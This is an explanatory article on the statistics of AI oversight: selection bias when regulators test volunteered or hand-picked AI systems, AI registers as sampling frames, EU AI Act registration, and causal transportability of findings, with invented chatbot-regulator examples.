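# Can lessons from hand-picked AI oversight cases be applied to AI systems at large?

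## What is a hand-picked AI oversight case, and what is it supposed to tell us?

AI oversight is the checking of artificial intelligence systems by regulators, auditors, researchers and the companies that build or use them. It includes tests of a model, inspections of a company, investigations after an accident and trial schemes in which a regulator works with a company. All of this takes time and expertise, so overseers look closely at a few systems, which are rarely a random sample, and then write rules or guidance for many more.

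In an invented example, 400 companies in one country offer customer-service chatbots, and the consumer regulator invites them to submit theirs for testing. Six do. The regulator's staff ask each chatbot 2,000 questions about refunds and cancellations and find that about one answer in fifty is wrong. The six companies then add a filter that passes doubtful questions to a human, and wrong answers fall by half. Based on this result, the regulator requires all 400 companies to install the filter and check their own chatbots once a year.

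Whether that rule makes sense depends mostly on the 394 chatbots nobody tested. Each of the six tested chatbots is an *oversight case*, meaning one AI system, or one organisation's use of it, that somebody tested, audited, supervised or investigated and drew a lesson from. The six are *hand-picked* because they entered the study by volunteering or by somebody's choice, not by chance. All 400 chatbots make up the *target population*, the systems the regulator means to apply the lesson to. A *sampling frame* is a list of the target population from which an overseer could draw cases. The regulator could have used such a list to pick thirty companies at random.

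*External validity*, a term from social science methodology, is the degree to which a finding holds outside the cases that produced it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments that compare people working with and without AI, adopts the version of Shadish, Cook and Campbell, who ask whether a causal relationship still holds when the people, settings, treatments and outcomes change. Under these guidelines, each study should state the population, task, organisational setting and AI implementation for which its findings are meant to hold. The invented regulator did not state these limits and wrote about chatbots in general after testing only six volunteers on refunds.

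### How cases get chosen

Overseers learn about systems in five main ways. Four of the examples below come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

- The firm volunteers: a start-up applies for a place in a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator supervises selected firms while they test a product.
- The regulator picks: the AI Office, the EU's central AI supervisor, orders an on-site inspection of one company.
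- Harm draws attention: "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, spread until EU legislators banned them.
- The system is prominent: the European Commission supervises AI built into very large online platforms, because of their reach.
- Access is easy: a university team tests the models it can download and leaves alone the one that sorts claims inside an insurance company.

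The routes to selection overlap, since a famous chatbot has more users, who make more complaints, which attract more researchers. They can also bias findings in opposite directions, because a firm that expects to fail has little reason to volunteer, while selection based on harm picks out the systems that did worst. The size of the bias depends on how strongly a system's chance of selection correlates with what the overseer measures.

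At least one study directly compares prominent AI models with less prominent ones. Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing AI models, and most models there come with a "model card", a page of documentation. According to *Learning From the Best* (2026), Jones and colleagues graded these cards from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than the bottom 1,000. An auditor who looked only at popular models would therefore overestimate the quality of documentation across the site. The grades did not measure whether popular models are also safer or more accurate.

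### Four kinds of lesson

The invented regulator has learned four things from its six chatbots, and the evidence it needs is different for each.

One authentic transcript is enough to show that chatbots can misstate a customer's refund rights, almost regardless of how the chatbot came to be tested. Some legal rules also require evidence about only one system. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make nude images of real people without consent, for example, covers a system not designed for that purpose if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An authority enforcing the ban against one app has to establish those facts about that app, but doesn't need to survey the market. However, good results from a few hand-picked systems don't show that the others work properly. If all six chatbots had answered perfectly, the other 394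 could still have been giving customers wrong answers.

The regulator has also learned that one in fifty of the 12,000 answers from six volunteers contained an error. To estimate the rate for the whole market, it needs cases drawn at random from a list of that market, or a defensible way to correct for who came forward. More transcripts of failures will not help, because they do not show the total number of answers, which is needed to calculate a rate.

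A case may also be meant to show the *effect* of a measure. Wrong answers halved after the firms installed the filter, but a supplier may have updated the underlying model in the same month. *Principles and Guidelines* lists model updates during a study as a threat to causal claims, along with undisclosed AI use in the comparison group. A lesson about effects therefore needs a comparison with what would have happened without the measure, ideally through random assignment. Even a sound comparison shows the effect only in the setting studied. For example, a filter that hands questions to a human achieves little in a company with nobody on duty at night.

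Finally, the staff have learned *how to test* a chatbot: which questions expose errors, how many are enough, and what access to ask for. The evidence for this kind of lesson is whether the procedure catches deliberately planted faults and whether a second team gets the same result. Testing a few very different chatbots, chosen deliberately, may reveal more about the procedure than testing a random handful. It is also less of a problem here that the companies volunteered, but it is still a problem, because a procedure worked out with cooperative companies may fail with one that hands over nothing.

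Problems arise when people use evidence for one kind of lesson to support another. For example, a scandal shows that something can happen, but people in public debate treat it as common. Or a regulator learns how to run tests from a pilot, but the pilot is then presented in a press release as proof that the products are safe.

### Other situations, other systems

An overseer may want to generalise from test results in two ways. One is from the situations tested to other situations for the same system, such as from questions about refunds to questions about warranties, or from English to Polish. The other is from the systems tested to other systems. Success at one does not help with the other, so even a million prompts put to one model would not show how other systems behave.

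A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a tester draws *k* systems at random from a large population and puts *m* randomly chosen questions to each. The variance of the average fault rate is then

B/k + W/(k × m)

where B is the variance of fault rates between systems and W is the variance from one answer to the next within a system. Extra questions shrink only the second term. Say the true fault rates of chatbots have a standard deviation of two percentage points. With six systems and 2,000 questions each, the typical error from having so few systems is about 0.8 percentage points, and the error from the limited number of questions about 0.13. Raising the questions to a million per system cuts the 0.13 to less than 0.01 and leaves the 0.8 where it was. With a single system the tester cannot even estimate B, because one system has no spread. And all this assumes a random draw. Hand-picking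 can add an error that no number of questions removes.

Randomised trials are open to the same confusion. In the experiments that *Principles and Guidelines* covers, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI tool. Random assignment protects the comparison between the groups, but it doesn't make the tool representative of AI tools. A trial with 5,000 participants and one model still tests only one model. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore treats a single study as evidence about a specific configuration, not about AI in general.

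The two questions are not always easy to separate, because AI systems change. A chatbot with a new underlying model, or new instructions from its owner, may behave like a different product even if its name stays the same. EU law counts further units of a high-risk system already on the market as the same type and model while the design stays unchanged, but applies the full set of duties after a significant change in design. That is a reasonable starting point for judging whether last year's test still holds, though a small change in design can cause a large change in behaviour.

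### Why nobody has a list of AI systems

An overseer could avoid hand-picking by drawing cases at random, but that requires a sampling frame, which is a list of all the systems to draw from. For AI systems in general, only partial lists exist, most of them from governments. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites one count of 69 active repositories worldwide in 2024 and another of 34 registers in the EU alone in 2025.

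The widest comparison, Das and Guha's *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability* (2026), compiles 8,368 records of government AI covering 72 countries. The US federal inventory supplied 3,611 of them, the Dutch register 1,507 and the British one 133. These totals depend on who has to report and on what counts as an entry, which may be a system, a use case or an application, so they don't show that Dutch public bodies use eleven times as much AI as British ones. Reporting is also often optional. In a survey of 36 countries by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, 35 used AI somewhere in government, but only three had a mandatory repository of uses and ten more had a voluntary one.

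The lists vary in make-up as much as in length. In the Dutch list, 91% of records describe operational systems, while 65.5% of Colombia's describe systems still in development. Five agencies, led by NASA, supplied 58.2% of the US entries. Canada published its first government-wide register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) analyses all 409 systems in it. Das and Guha found that only the French and US lists have a field for external evaluation, so most registers offer no systematic way to tell which systems have ever been an oversight case.

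When two lists cover the same country, they mostly contain different entries. Public Sector Tech Watch, a repository covering many European countries, has 168 Dutch records, and Das and Guha could match only nine of them to the national register. Ecologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate the size of an animal population. They multiply the sizes of the catches and divide by the number of animals caught both times. The same calculation gives about 28,000 government AI systems for the Netherlands and about 240 for Norway, although the Dutch population is only roughly three times as large. Neither estimate is credible, because the method requires independent catches and reliable matching, and Das and Guha warn that differences in naming, language and reporting units may have hidden genuine matches. They conclude that registers should be understood "not as censuses".

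Part of the difficulty is that AI systems have no natural boundaries. It is unclear, for example, whether a spreadsheet forecast counts as AI, or whether a language model that serves twelve departments is one system or twelve. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) calls the place where such hard cases fall the "classification boundary", and cautions that claims of completeness can hide the work and decisions behind a list.

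Outside government, the longest lists are on model-hosting sites. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used a set of 1.86 million from a little over a year earlier. Its researchers had to assemble the full set themselves because the site's interface caps each list at 1,000 models. Poor records also make it hard to sample by type of model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical field missing or wrong, and another of 159,000 models in which 14% disclosed their training data.

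A model also differs from a system, because one model may run inside a thousand products or none. Many entries are near-copies. In October, for example, the trending models included one by the Chinese company DeepSeek and two altered versions of it from other uploaders. The leading closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, are missing.

Even the share of systems that pose serious risks is uncertain. The European Commission states on its *AI Act* page that most AI systems pose limited to no risk, but it gives no percentage. Calculating one would require counting all AI systems and judging each use, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their purpose. For example, a language model that is harmless as a writing aid can be high-risk when used to sort job applications.

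The AI Act provides for a register of high-risk systems, which would be the nearest thing to a sampling frame in this field, but its coverage is deliberately limited. Article 49, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, applies only to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, so the register leaves out AI safety parts inside products such as medical devices. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Companies must register a system in an Annex III area even if they judge it harmless. According to the law firm Cooley, legislators rejected a proposal to drop this duty but shortened the form.

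The 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, was that the technical standards were late. In practice, the duty to register has probably moved to December 2027 as well, although the amendment sets no new date for it. The amendment delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 49* page places registration in Section 5. But Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk, and until those apply, the duty to register has little to apply to. Secure Privacy also states that registration has moved to December 2027, though it sells compliance software and is a weak authority on the point.

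Delay also means that fewer systems will have to be registered, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in the autumn of 2027, for example, can stay off the register as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design and no public authority is meant to use it.

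## How does the choice of cases change the answer?

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems of the same kind, each run by a different firm, and a regulator wants to know how many would fail a safety test. Of these firms, 200 have compliance staff, and 10% of their systems would fail. The other 800 have none, and 40% of their systems would fail. The overall failure rate is 34%, but the regulator doesn't know that and asks for volunteers. Half of the firms with compliance staff volunteer, and 5% of the firms without.

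| Firms | Systems | Would fail | Volunteers | Volunteers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With compliance staff | 200 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Without compliance staff | 800 | 320 | 40 | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 340 | 140 | 26 |

Of the 140 volunteers, 26 (18.6%) fail. The regulator's figure is 15.4 percentage points too low, even though every test result is correct and no firm has hidden anything.

### How large is the error?

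The size of the error depends on each system's *inclusion probability*, p, which is the chance that it ends up among the cases studied. p is 0.5 if the system's firm has compliance staff and 0.05 if it doesn't. The outcome, Y, is 1 for a system that would fail and 0 for one that would pass. E is the average over all 1,000 systems.

A system with a high p turns up among the cases more often, so it counts for more in their average. Unless there are very few cases, that average is close to

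E[pY] / E[p]

The regulator wanted E[Y], the plain average. Subtracting it gives the error:

(E[pY] − E[p] × E[Y]) / E[p]

The top line is the definition of the covariance of p and Y, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. So

bias = Cov(p, Y) / E[p]

In the invented market, E[pY] is 0.026, E[p] is 0.14 and E[Y] is 0.34. The covariance of p and Y is 0.026 − (0.14 × 0.34) = −0.0216. Dividing that by E[p] gives −0.154, which is the 15.4-point difference.

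Survey statisticians have long used this relation to study people who don't answer questionnaires, and *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) traces it to work by Bethlehem in 1988. Olsen, Orr and colleagues (2012), in *External Validity in Policy Evaluations That Choose Sites Purposively*, brought it to trials of public programmes. Officials usually pick the schools or welfare offices for such a trial deliberately. Olsen and colleagues treat these sites as a random sample in which each site had its own unknown chance of selection, and Y becomes the programme's impact at the site. Because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, their version has three factors:

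bias = correlation of p and Y × (standard deviation of p / mean of p) × standard deviation of Y

The middle factor, the coefficient of variation of p, measures how unequal the chances of selection are. For the 1,000 systems, the three factors are −0.253, 1.286 and 0.474, and their product is again −0.154.

*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists the same three ingredients, and the bias disappears if any one of them is zero. Hand-picking does no harm if all the systems behave alike, for example because they are copies of one program with the same settings. It also does little harm if the reason for the choice has nothing to do with the result. For example, a regulator might test the firms nearest to its office, and distance from the office may be unrelated to failure.

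### Too good or too bad

The bias has the same sign as the correlation, which was negative for the volunteers. Suppose the regulator instead samples systems it has received complaints about, and these include about half of the 340 systems that would fail and about 5% of the 660 that would pass. Its sample would then contain 170 failing systems and 33 passing ones, a failure rate of 84%. The estimate from the volunteers was 19%, and the true rate is 34%.

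Bias in the failure rate is also a poor guide to bias in the effect of a remedy. Suppose a filter halves failures in every firm, cutting them by 5 percentage points in firms with compliance staff and by 20 points in firms without. The average cut is 17 points across the market but 9.3 points among the volunteers. A regulator who studied only the volunteers would overestimate the market's safety and underestimate the filter's benefit in points. The regulator could still correctly conclude that the filter halves failures across the market, because in this example it does so in every firm.

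### Why more volunteers don't help

Suppose the regulator doubles both response rates by advertising more. All 200 firms with compliance staff now take part, along with 80 of the others. Of these 280 systems, 52 fail, or 18.6%, the same rate as before. Doubling every p doubles both the covariance and the mean of p, so their ratio, and therefore the error, stays the same. The error falls only if the response rate rises by a larger factor among the kind of firm that mostly stayed away.

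The larger sample also makes the result look more precise. A statistician who mistook the volunteers for a random sample would report a margin of error of ±6.4 points with 140 systems and ±4.6 points with 280. Both ranges exclude the true 34%, and the estimate is off by 4.7 standard errors with 140 systems and 6.6 with 280. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling in the 2024 US presidential election, derives that the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size if the share of the population sampled and the correlation between responding and voting preference both stay fixed.

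The statistician Xiao-Li Meng named this the Big Data Paradox in 2018. Meng's formula, which *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets out, replaces the chance of selection with the fact of it. R is 1 for every system in the sample and 0 for the rest, N is the size of the population and n the size of the sample:

error = correlation of R and Y × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation of Y

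This is exact for any sample, random or not. Under random sampling, the correlation is close to zero, typically about 1/√N, or 0.03 for 1,000 systems. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), samples not drawn at random don't guarantee a correlation this close to zero. For the 140 volunteers, it is −0.13.

Even a tiny correlation can cause a large error when the population is large. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the example of survey data from 2.3 million potential voters before the 2016 US presidential election, about 1% of those eligible. The correlation between being in the data and voting for Donald Trump was only about −0.005. But the square root is about 10 and the standard deviation of a near-even vote is about 0.5, so the data understated Trump's share by about 2.5 percentage points (0.005 × 10 × 0.5). A random sample of about 400 voters who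 all answered truthfully would have been as accurate. By the same calculation, the regulator's 140 volunteers give about as accurate an estimate as nine systems drawn at random.

The regulator cannot calculate this correlation from the volunteers' results, because it depends on the outcomes of systems outside the volunteer group. In the election example, the official count eventually supplied the missing figure, but no such count exists for AI failures.

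### Looking for causes among failures

Investigators who study only failed systems can mistake a common feature for a cause of failure. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 systems run on a language model from the same supplier, and the failure rate is 34% with or without that model. Then 306 of the 340 failing systems use it. An investigator who reads only failure reports will see the model in nine out of ten and may well blame it. Comparing these reports with systems that passed would show that systems using the model fail no more often than the others, since nine in ten of the passing systems use it too.

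Choosing cases for a file in different ways can even create a false pattern. Suppose 100 of the systems are famous and fail at the same 34% rate as the rest. The regulator reviews every famous system but reviews obscure ones only after they fail. Its file then contains 100 famous systems, of which 34 failed, and 306 obscure ones, all of which failed. Famous systems appear less likely to fail, although fame makes no difference. Statisticians call this *collider bias*. It arises because either fame or failure is enough to put a system in the file, so any system there that isn't famous must have failed.

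Political scientists argued over this problem because they often study revolutions by looking only at countries that had one. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Barbara Geddes tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases picked without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed for all three. Geddes hand-picked these studies to make a point, so they show that the error happens in good research but not how often.

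Cases usually shouldn't be picked by their outcome, but *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* makes an exception for testing whether a condition must be present for the outcome to happen. If someone claims that only firms without compliance staff have failing systems, the failures are the right place to look, and the 20 failing systems at firms with such staff refute the claim. However, failures alone can't show how much compliance staff reduce the risk, because that requires comparing the failure rates with and without them.

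### Too few cases

A small sample brings a different kind of error. Suppose the regulator draws 17 systems at random from another market and none of them fails. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^17, which is still about 5% when q is 16%. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 16%, so one system in seven could still be faulty. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 random systems without a failure.

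Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, use this weakness to argue against picking a handful of cases purely at random. They have a point, since five random systems can easily all be of one type. But adding more random cases corrects this error, whereas adding more volunteers did not change the 15.4 points. The 16% bound also holds only for a random draw. If the 17 systems had volunteered, we could not calculate a limit on the failure rate among the others from their results alone.

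A small random sample is sometimes more accurate than a larger group of volunteers. In the market of 1,000 systems, an estimate from 17 randomly chosen systems would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, which is poor but still closer than the estimate from 140 volunteers.

### What the unseen systems could be like

The economist Charles Manski has developed a way to work out what hand-picked cases establish with no assumptions at all about the rest. Horowitz and Manski (1995) noted that missing answers usually make a single estimate depend on untestable assumptions, but still allow upper and lower bounds. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, derive the bounds from an identity:

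overall rate = rate among the seen × share seen + rate among the unseen × share unseen

The regulator knows that 26 of the 140 volunteers failed, but not how many of the 860 untested systems would. The failure rate for the whole market could therefore be anywhere from 2.6% (26 of 1,000), if all 860 would pass, to 88.6% (886 of 1,000), if all 860 would fail. The range is 86 percentage points wide because nobody tested 86% of the systems, so testing the 140 volunteers more thoroughly would not narrow it.

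Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint, here 45.6%, for a regulator who must name one figure and wants to limit the worst possible error. The midpoint can be wrong by at most 43 percentage points, while the volunteers' 18.6% could be wrong by 70. But the midpoint is pulled towards 50% whatever the subject, so it is a strange estimate for a fault that everyone has good reason to think is rare.

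A regulator with 860 untested systems has no track record to justify narrowing such bounds, even if they seem too wide to use. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, with 1,532 respondents and a response rate of about 1.4%. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 points, but their formula for the total margin, which allows for any possible views among the people who didn't respond, gives about 49. Pollsters can tell from past elections that national polls don't miss by anything like 49 points, so people who refuse to answer can't be as different as the worst case allows.

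Even very wide bounds can settle some decisions. If a yearly check is worth its cost whenever more than 2% of systems fail, the lower bound of 2.6% is enough to justify it. For other decisions, the regulator can add assumptions and see how much they narrow the bounds. If it is confident that the untested systems fail at least as often as the volunteers did, but no more than 60% of the time, the range shrinks to between 18.6% and 54.2%, and anyone who disputes that result can see which assumptions it depends on.

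### The evidence from school districts

Education researchers have measured selection bias in trials directly, using Reading First, a US federal scheme to improve the teaching of reading. They could do this because they had data on the scheme's whole population as well as on the kind of district that joins studies. Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2016), in *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly*, took the lists of school districts that had joined 11 other education studies, none of which had picked its districts at random, and estimated what a trial of Reading First would have found in those districts.

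On average, the estimated impact was 0.10 standard deviations lower than in the wider population, which is about the gap between pupils at the 50th and 54th percentiles. In *Assessing Methods to Reduce the External Validity Bias*, Orr, Olsen and colleagues (2012) judged this bias to be as large as the error from a fairly naive study without random assignment. On that estimate, a perfectly randomised trial in unrepresentative districts could mislead about as badly as a crude comparison in representative ones. The estimate comes from a single programme, though, and the bias in other programmes could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

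The choice of sites can bias a result even when nobody is trying to make a programme look good. The districts that were studied made Reading First look worse, which would be surprising if officials had picked places where it would do well. Olsen (2022), in *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies*, explains that recruiters approach districts that are likely to agree and can supply many pupils. The districts in the resulting samples are much larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average. *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations* found a similar pattern in English welfare pilots, where districts with more clients were consistently more likely to become pilot sites. It found no sign that officials directly favoured districts where the measure would work better, at least on a narrow definition of such districts.

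Researchers know how the chosen districts differ, so they could try to adjust for it. This would work perfectly in the invented market. Weighting the volunteers with and without compliance staff by their true shares of 20% and 80% gives the correct failure rate of 34%, because within each group the volunteers fail exactly as often as the rest. It is less clear whether adjustment works for school districts. Orr and colleagues planned to test several such adjustments on the Reading First data, and Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2017), in *How Much Can External Validity Bias Be Reduced*, proposed a test using district size, urban location and economic disadvantage. Neither conference abstract reports a result. Nor does *Testing Different Methods of Improving the External Validity of Impact Evaluations*, the project record from the Institute of Education Sciences, the US education department's research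 arm. These sources therefore don't show whether adjustment would remove the bias found in the published estimate.

A few standard traits may not be enough. Olsen points out that researchers rarely have data from every eligible site on the traits that change a programme's impact. Researchers testing extra maths teaching, for example, would need to know how much maths each school already teaches, which the public database of all US schools doesn't record. *Beyond reweighting* cites an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' measured traits explained less than 10% of the differences in results between sites.

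Adjusting a sample to match the population can also make an estimate less accurate. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) considers a staff survey in which satisfaction itself affects who replies. If satisfaction also affects, say, who becomes a supervisor, weighting the replies to match the true share of supervisors can increase the error. The same could happen to a regulator that weights test results to match the share of firms with compliance staff, if firms with faulty systems both avoid testing and put off hiring such staff.

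Changing how researchers pick sites has worked better, at least in simulations. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Site Selection When Participation is Voluntary* describes how a later team drew repeated samples from US school data and from a study of Head Start, a federal preschool programme. The team compared purposive selection with random selection and with "balanced" selection, which matches the sample to the population on known traits. Random and balanced selection both produced less bias than purposive selection, even when a large share of sites refused to take part.

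## When can a finding be carried over to other systems?

A regulator usually wants to know both how many systems fail and what a remedy would do. Suppose it randomly picks half of the 140 volunteers from the market of 1,000 systems for a compulsory outside test and leaves the other half alone. In firms with compliance staff, the test cuts failures by 8 percentage points, from 10% to 2%, because someone there fixes what the testers find. In firms without such staff, it cuts failures by only 2 points, from 40% to 38%. Having compliance staff is therefore an *effect modifier*, a characteristic that changes the size of a measure's effect.

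The average cut among the 140 volunteers is 6.3 points, because 100 of them have compliance staff. It would be 3.2 points across all 1,000 firms, where only one in five has such staff. (This example leaves out chance, which with so few volunteers could move the measured cut by about 12 points either way.) Even though the random assignment was sound, a regulator that applied the volunteers' result to all firms would promise the public about twice the benefit it could deliver.

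Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when an analyst can correct this kind of error. They call an effect *transportable* if the analyst can compute a single value for it from observations and experiments in the study population and only observations in the target population. Whether this is possible depends on what the analyst is willing to assume about how the two populations differ.

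### Arrows and difference marks

The assumptions go into a *causal graph*, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second. The regulator's graph has three variables: compliance staff (z), the outside test (x) and failure (y). Arrows run from both staff and test to failure. Another runs from staff to test, because firms with compliance staff more often buy such a test voluntarily. Each missing arrow is also an assumption. By drawing no arrow from test to staff, the regulator assumes that the test doesn't lead firms to hire compliance staff.

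The regulator can't just compare firms that bought a test with firms that didn't, because of the arrow from staff to test. That comparison uses P(y|x), the failure rate among firms that had the test, and those firms were more careful to begin with. The regulator needs P(y|do(x)), the failure rate if it imposed the test on every firm. The expression do(x) means removing whatever normally determines x, fixing x at one value and leaving every other mechanism as it was. Random assignment achieves this in practice, because chance rather than the firm determines who gets the test.

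A *selection diagram* is a causal graph with marks, usually written S, where two populations may differ. In the regulator's diagram, a mark points to compliance staff, because the share of firms that have them differs between the volunteers and the whole market. No mark points to failure, so the regulator assumes that among firms alike in staff and testing, failures happen in the same way in both groups. An analyst who marked every variable would have no reason to think that the populations share any mechanism, and could carry nothing over from the experiment.

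Pearl and Bareinboim had in mind populations that differ by nature, such as the residents of Los Angeles and New York. They treat samples drawn from one population by different criteria as a separate problem, and volunteers would fall under it. The same correction still works for volunteers if, among firms with similar compliance staff, the decision to volunteer is unrelated to their results.

### The transport formula

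A star marks the target population, here all 1,000 systems, so P*(y|do(x)) is the failure rate in the whole market if every firm had to take the test. The analyst first splits it by type of firm:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P*(y|do(x), z) × P*(z|do(x))

Σz means adding up over the values of z, here firms with and without compliance staff. This line is ordinary averaging and always holds, but the regulator can't use it yet because both factors describe an experiment that nobody has run.

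Two assumptions from the diagram solve this. The test doesn't change who has compliance staff, so P*(z|do(x)) is the same as P*(z), the share of firms of each type in the market. And no mark points to failure, so tested firms of a given type fail as often in the market as they do among the volunteers, which means that P*(y|do(x), z) equals P(y|do(x), z). Substituting both gives the *transport formula*:

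P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z) × P*(z)

The failure rates come from the experiment, and the shares come from a count in the market. With the test, the failure rate in the market would be 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 38% = 30.8%. The rate without the test is 34%, which gives the correct difference of 3.2 points.

Pearl and Bareinboim prove that the formula is valid whenever researchers have measured an *S-admissible* set of traits before treatment. A set of traits z is S-admissible if, once the experimenter has set x and the analyst knows z, knowing which population a system belongs to would not improve a prediction of y. On the diagram, this means that z blocks every route from a difference mark to y after the analyst erases the arrows into x. Marks that point only to x do not affect whether the formula is valid. For example, firms in the wider market may choose to buy fewer tests, but this doesn't matter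 because the experiment overrode the firms' choices.

In practice, analysts often apply the formula by *reweighting*, the method that corrected the volunteers' failure rate to 34%. Each volunteer with compliance staff counts 0.28 times, and each volunteer without them counts 2.8 times. This makes the estimate less precise, because the forty firms without compliance staff now account for four-fifths of the weight. The weighted sample is only about as informative as 61 equally weighted firms.

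The shares are easy to estimate. If the regulator called 100 randomly chosen firms and asked whether they had compliance staff, it would know the share that did to within about 8 points, and an error of that size would change the estimated effect by only half a point. But it would need a list of firms to call, and it would need to know to ask about compliance staff.

### A trait nobody recorded

Suppose the test helps only where managers are motivated to act on it, motivated managers are more likely to volunteer, and the regulator has no record of which managers are motivated.

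| Compliance staff | Managers motivated | Systems | Volunteers | Cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 80 | 10 points |
| Yes | No | 100 | 20 | None |
| No | Yes | 80 | 32 | 2.5 points |
| No | No | 720 | 8 | None |

The regulator's data are the same as before. The average cut is 8 points among volunteers with compliance staff and 2 among those without, and reweighting gives 3.2. The true figure for the market is 1.2 points, because the test would prevent 10 failures among the 100 firms in the top row, 2 among the 80 in the third and none elsewhere. Reweighting corrected for having too many firms with compliance staff among the volunteers, but not for having too many with motivated managers. On the diagram, motivation has both an arrow to failure and a difference mark, and knowing about compliance staff doesn't block that route. If the regulator could record motivation,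 it could weight the four groups by their true shares and get 1.2.

Unrecorded differences of this kind occur even when researchers try hard to avoid them. *Beyond reweighting* uses 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites around the world repeated the same psychology experiments as exactly as they could. It predicts the result at one site from the result at another, adjusting for participants' traits such as age, gender, education, income and political views. The true results fell outside the predicted ranges too often. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (2023) likewise found in several examples that differences in measured traits explained relatively little of the gap between an original study and its repetition. One possible reason it gives for the rest is subtle changes in how researchers carried out a treatment or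 measured its result. Outside tests of AI systems leave more room for such changes than scripted psychology experiments do, since two testing companies may ask a chatbot quite different questions.

### One table, three answers

An analyst can also go wrong with a trait that is on record. Suppose one country runs the experiment and a second country wants to use the result. The only trait on file is whether a firm's website names a compliance officer. The experiment gave these failure rates:

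| Website | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Names an officer | 2% | 10% |
| Names no officer | 38% | 40% |

In the study country, 71% of firms name an officer. In the second country, 20% do. A quarter of the firms there have already bought a test, and half of those name an officer, compared with a tenth of the rest. Pearl and Bareinboim use three small graphs, about age, language skills and a biological marker, to show that figures like these don't determine the answer. Their graphs translate into three stories about the officer.

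In one story, the officer was in place before the test and repairs the faults that the testers find. The officer is a true effect modifier, like age in Pearl and Bareinboim's example. The transport formula therefore applies, and using the second country's shares of 20% and 80% gives the result that the test would cut failures there by 3.2 points.

Alternatively, the officer may be only a name on a website. What really matters is how many engineers a firm employs, which nobody recorded, and firms with many engineers also tend to name an officer. Suppose firms in the second country have just as many engineers but see less point in naming anyone. The test would then work equally well in both countries, and the right formula makes no adjustment at all:

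P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x))

The correct figure is 6.3 points, and reweighting by the number of officers would wrongly halve it. In Pearl and Bareinboim's version, language skills stand in for age, and New Yorkers may learn a language younger than people in Los Angeles do without being a younger population. But if firms in the second country name fewer officers because they have fewer engineers, the unadjusted figure is wrong too.

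It is also possible that the test itself leads firms to appoint an officer, who then prevents failures. This matches the biological marker, which changes with the treatment and in turn affects the disease. The analyst must now weight by the share of officers that the test would produce:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z) × P*(z|x)

In the second country, half of the tested firms have an officer. If those firms were initially as ready as the others to appoint one, testing every firm would leave half of all firms with an officer and a failure rate of 20%. With no tests, one firm in ten would have an officer and 37% would fail, so testing every firm would cut the failure rate by 17 percentage points.

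The same failure rates and shares therefore support 3.2, 6.3 or 17 points, depending on which explanation is right. A good experiment can check whether testing leads firms to appoint officers, because tested firms in the study country would then have more officers than untested ones. No amount of data on tests, officers and failures can show whether the officers repair faults or are just names on a website, so someone has to find out what compliance officers actually do.

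### What the completeness theorem proves

Larger graphs may need longer formulas, or have none. Analysts look for these formulas with the *do-calculus*, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule applies only if the graph meets a stated condition. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes the aim as separating the do-operator from the difference marks. Terms without a difference mark can come from the experiment, and terms without a do can come from observing the target population. If the analyst can rewrite the target effect using only such terms, the result is its transport formula.

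Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, gave an algorithm that takes any selection diagram and either returns a correct formula for the effect in the target system or reports failure. They proved that the algorithm is *complete*, meaning that if it fails, no formula exists for that diagram and those data. They also showed that an effect is not transportable exactly when the diagram contains a pattern called an s-hedge.

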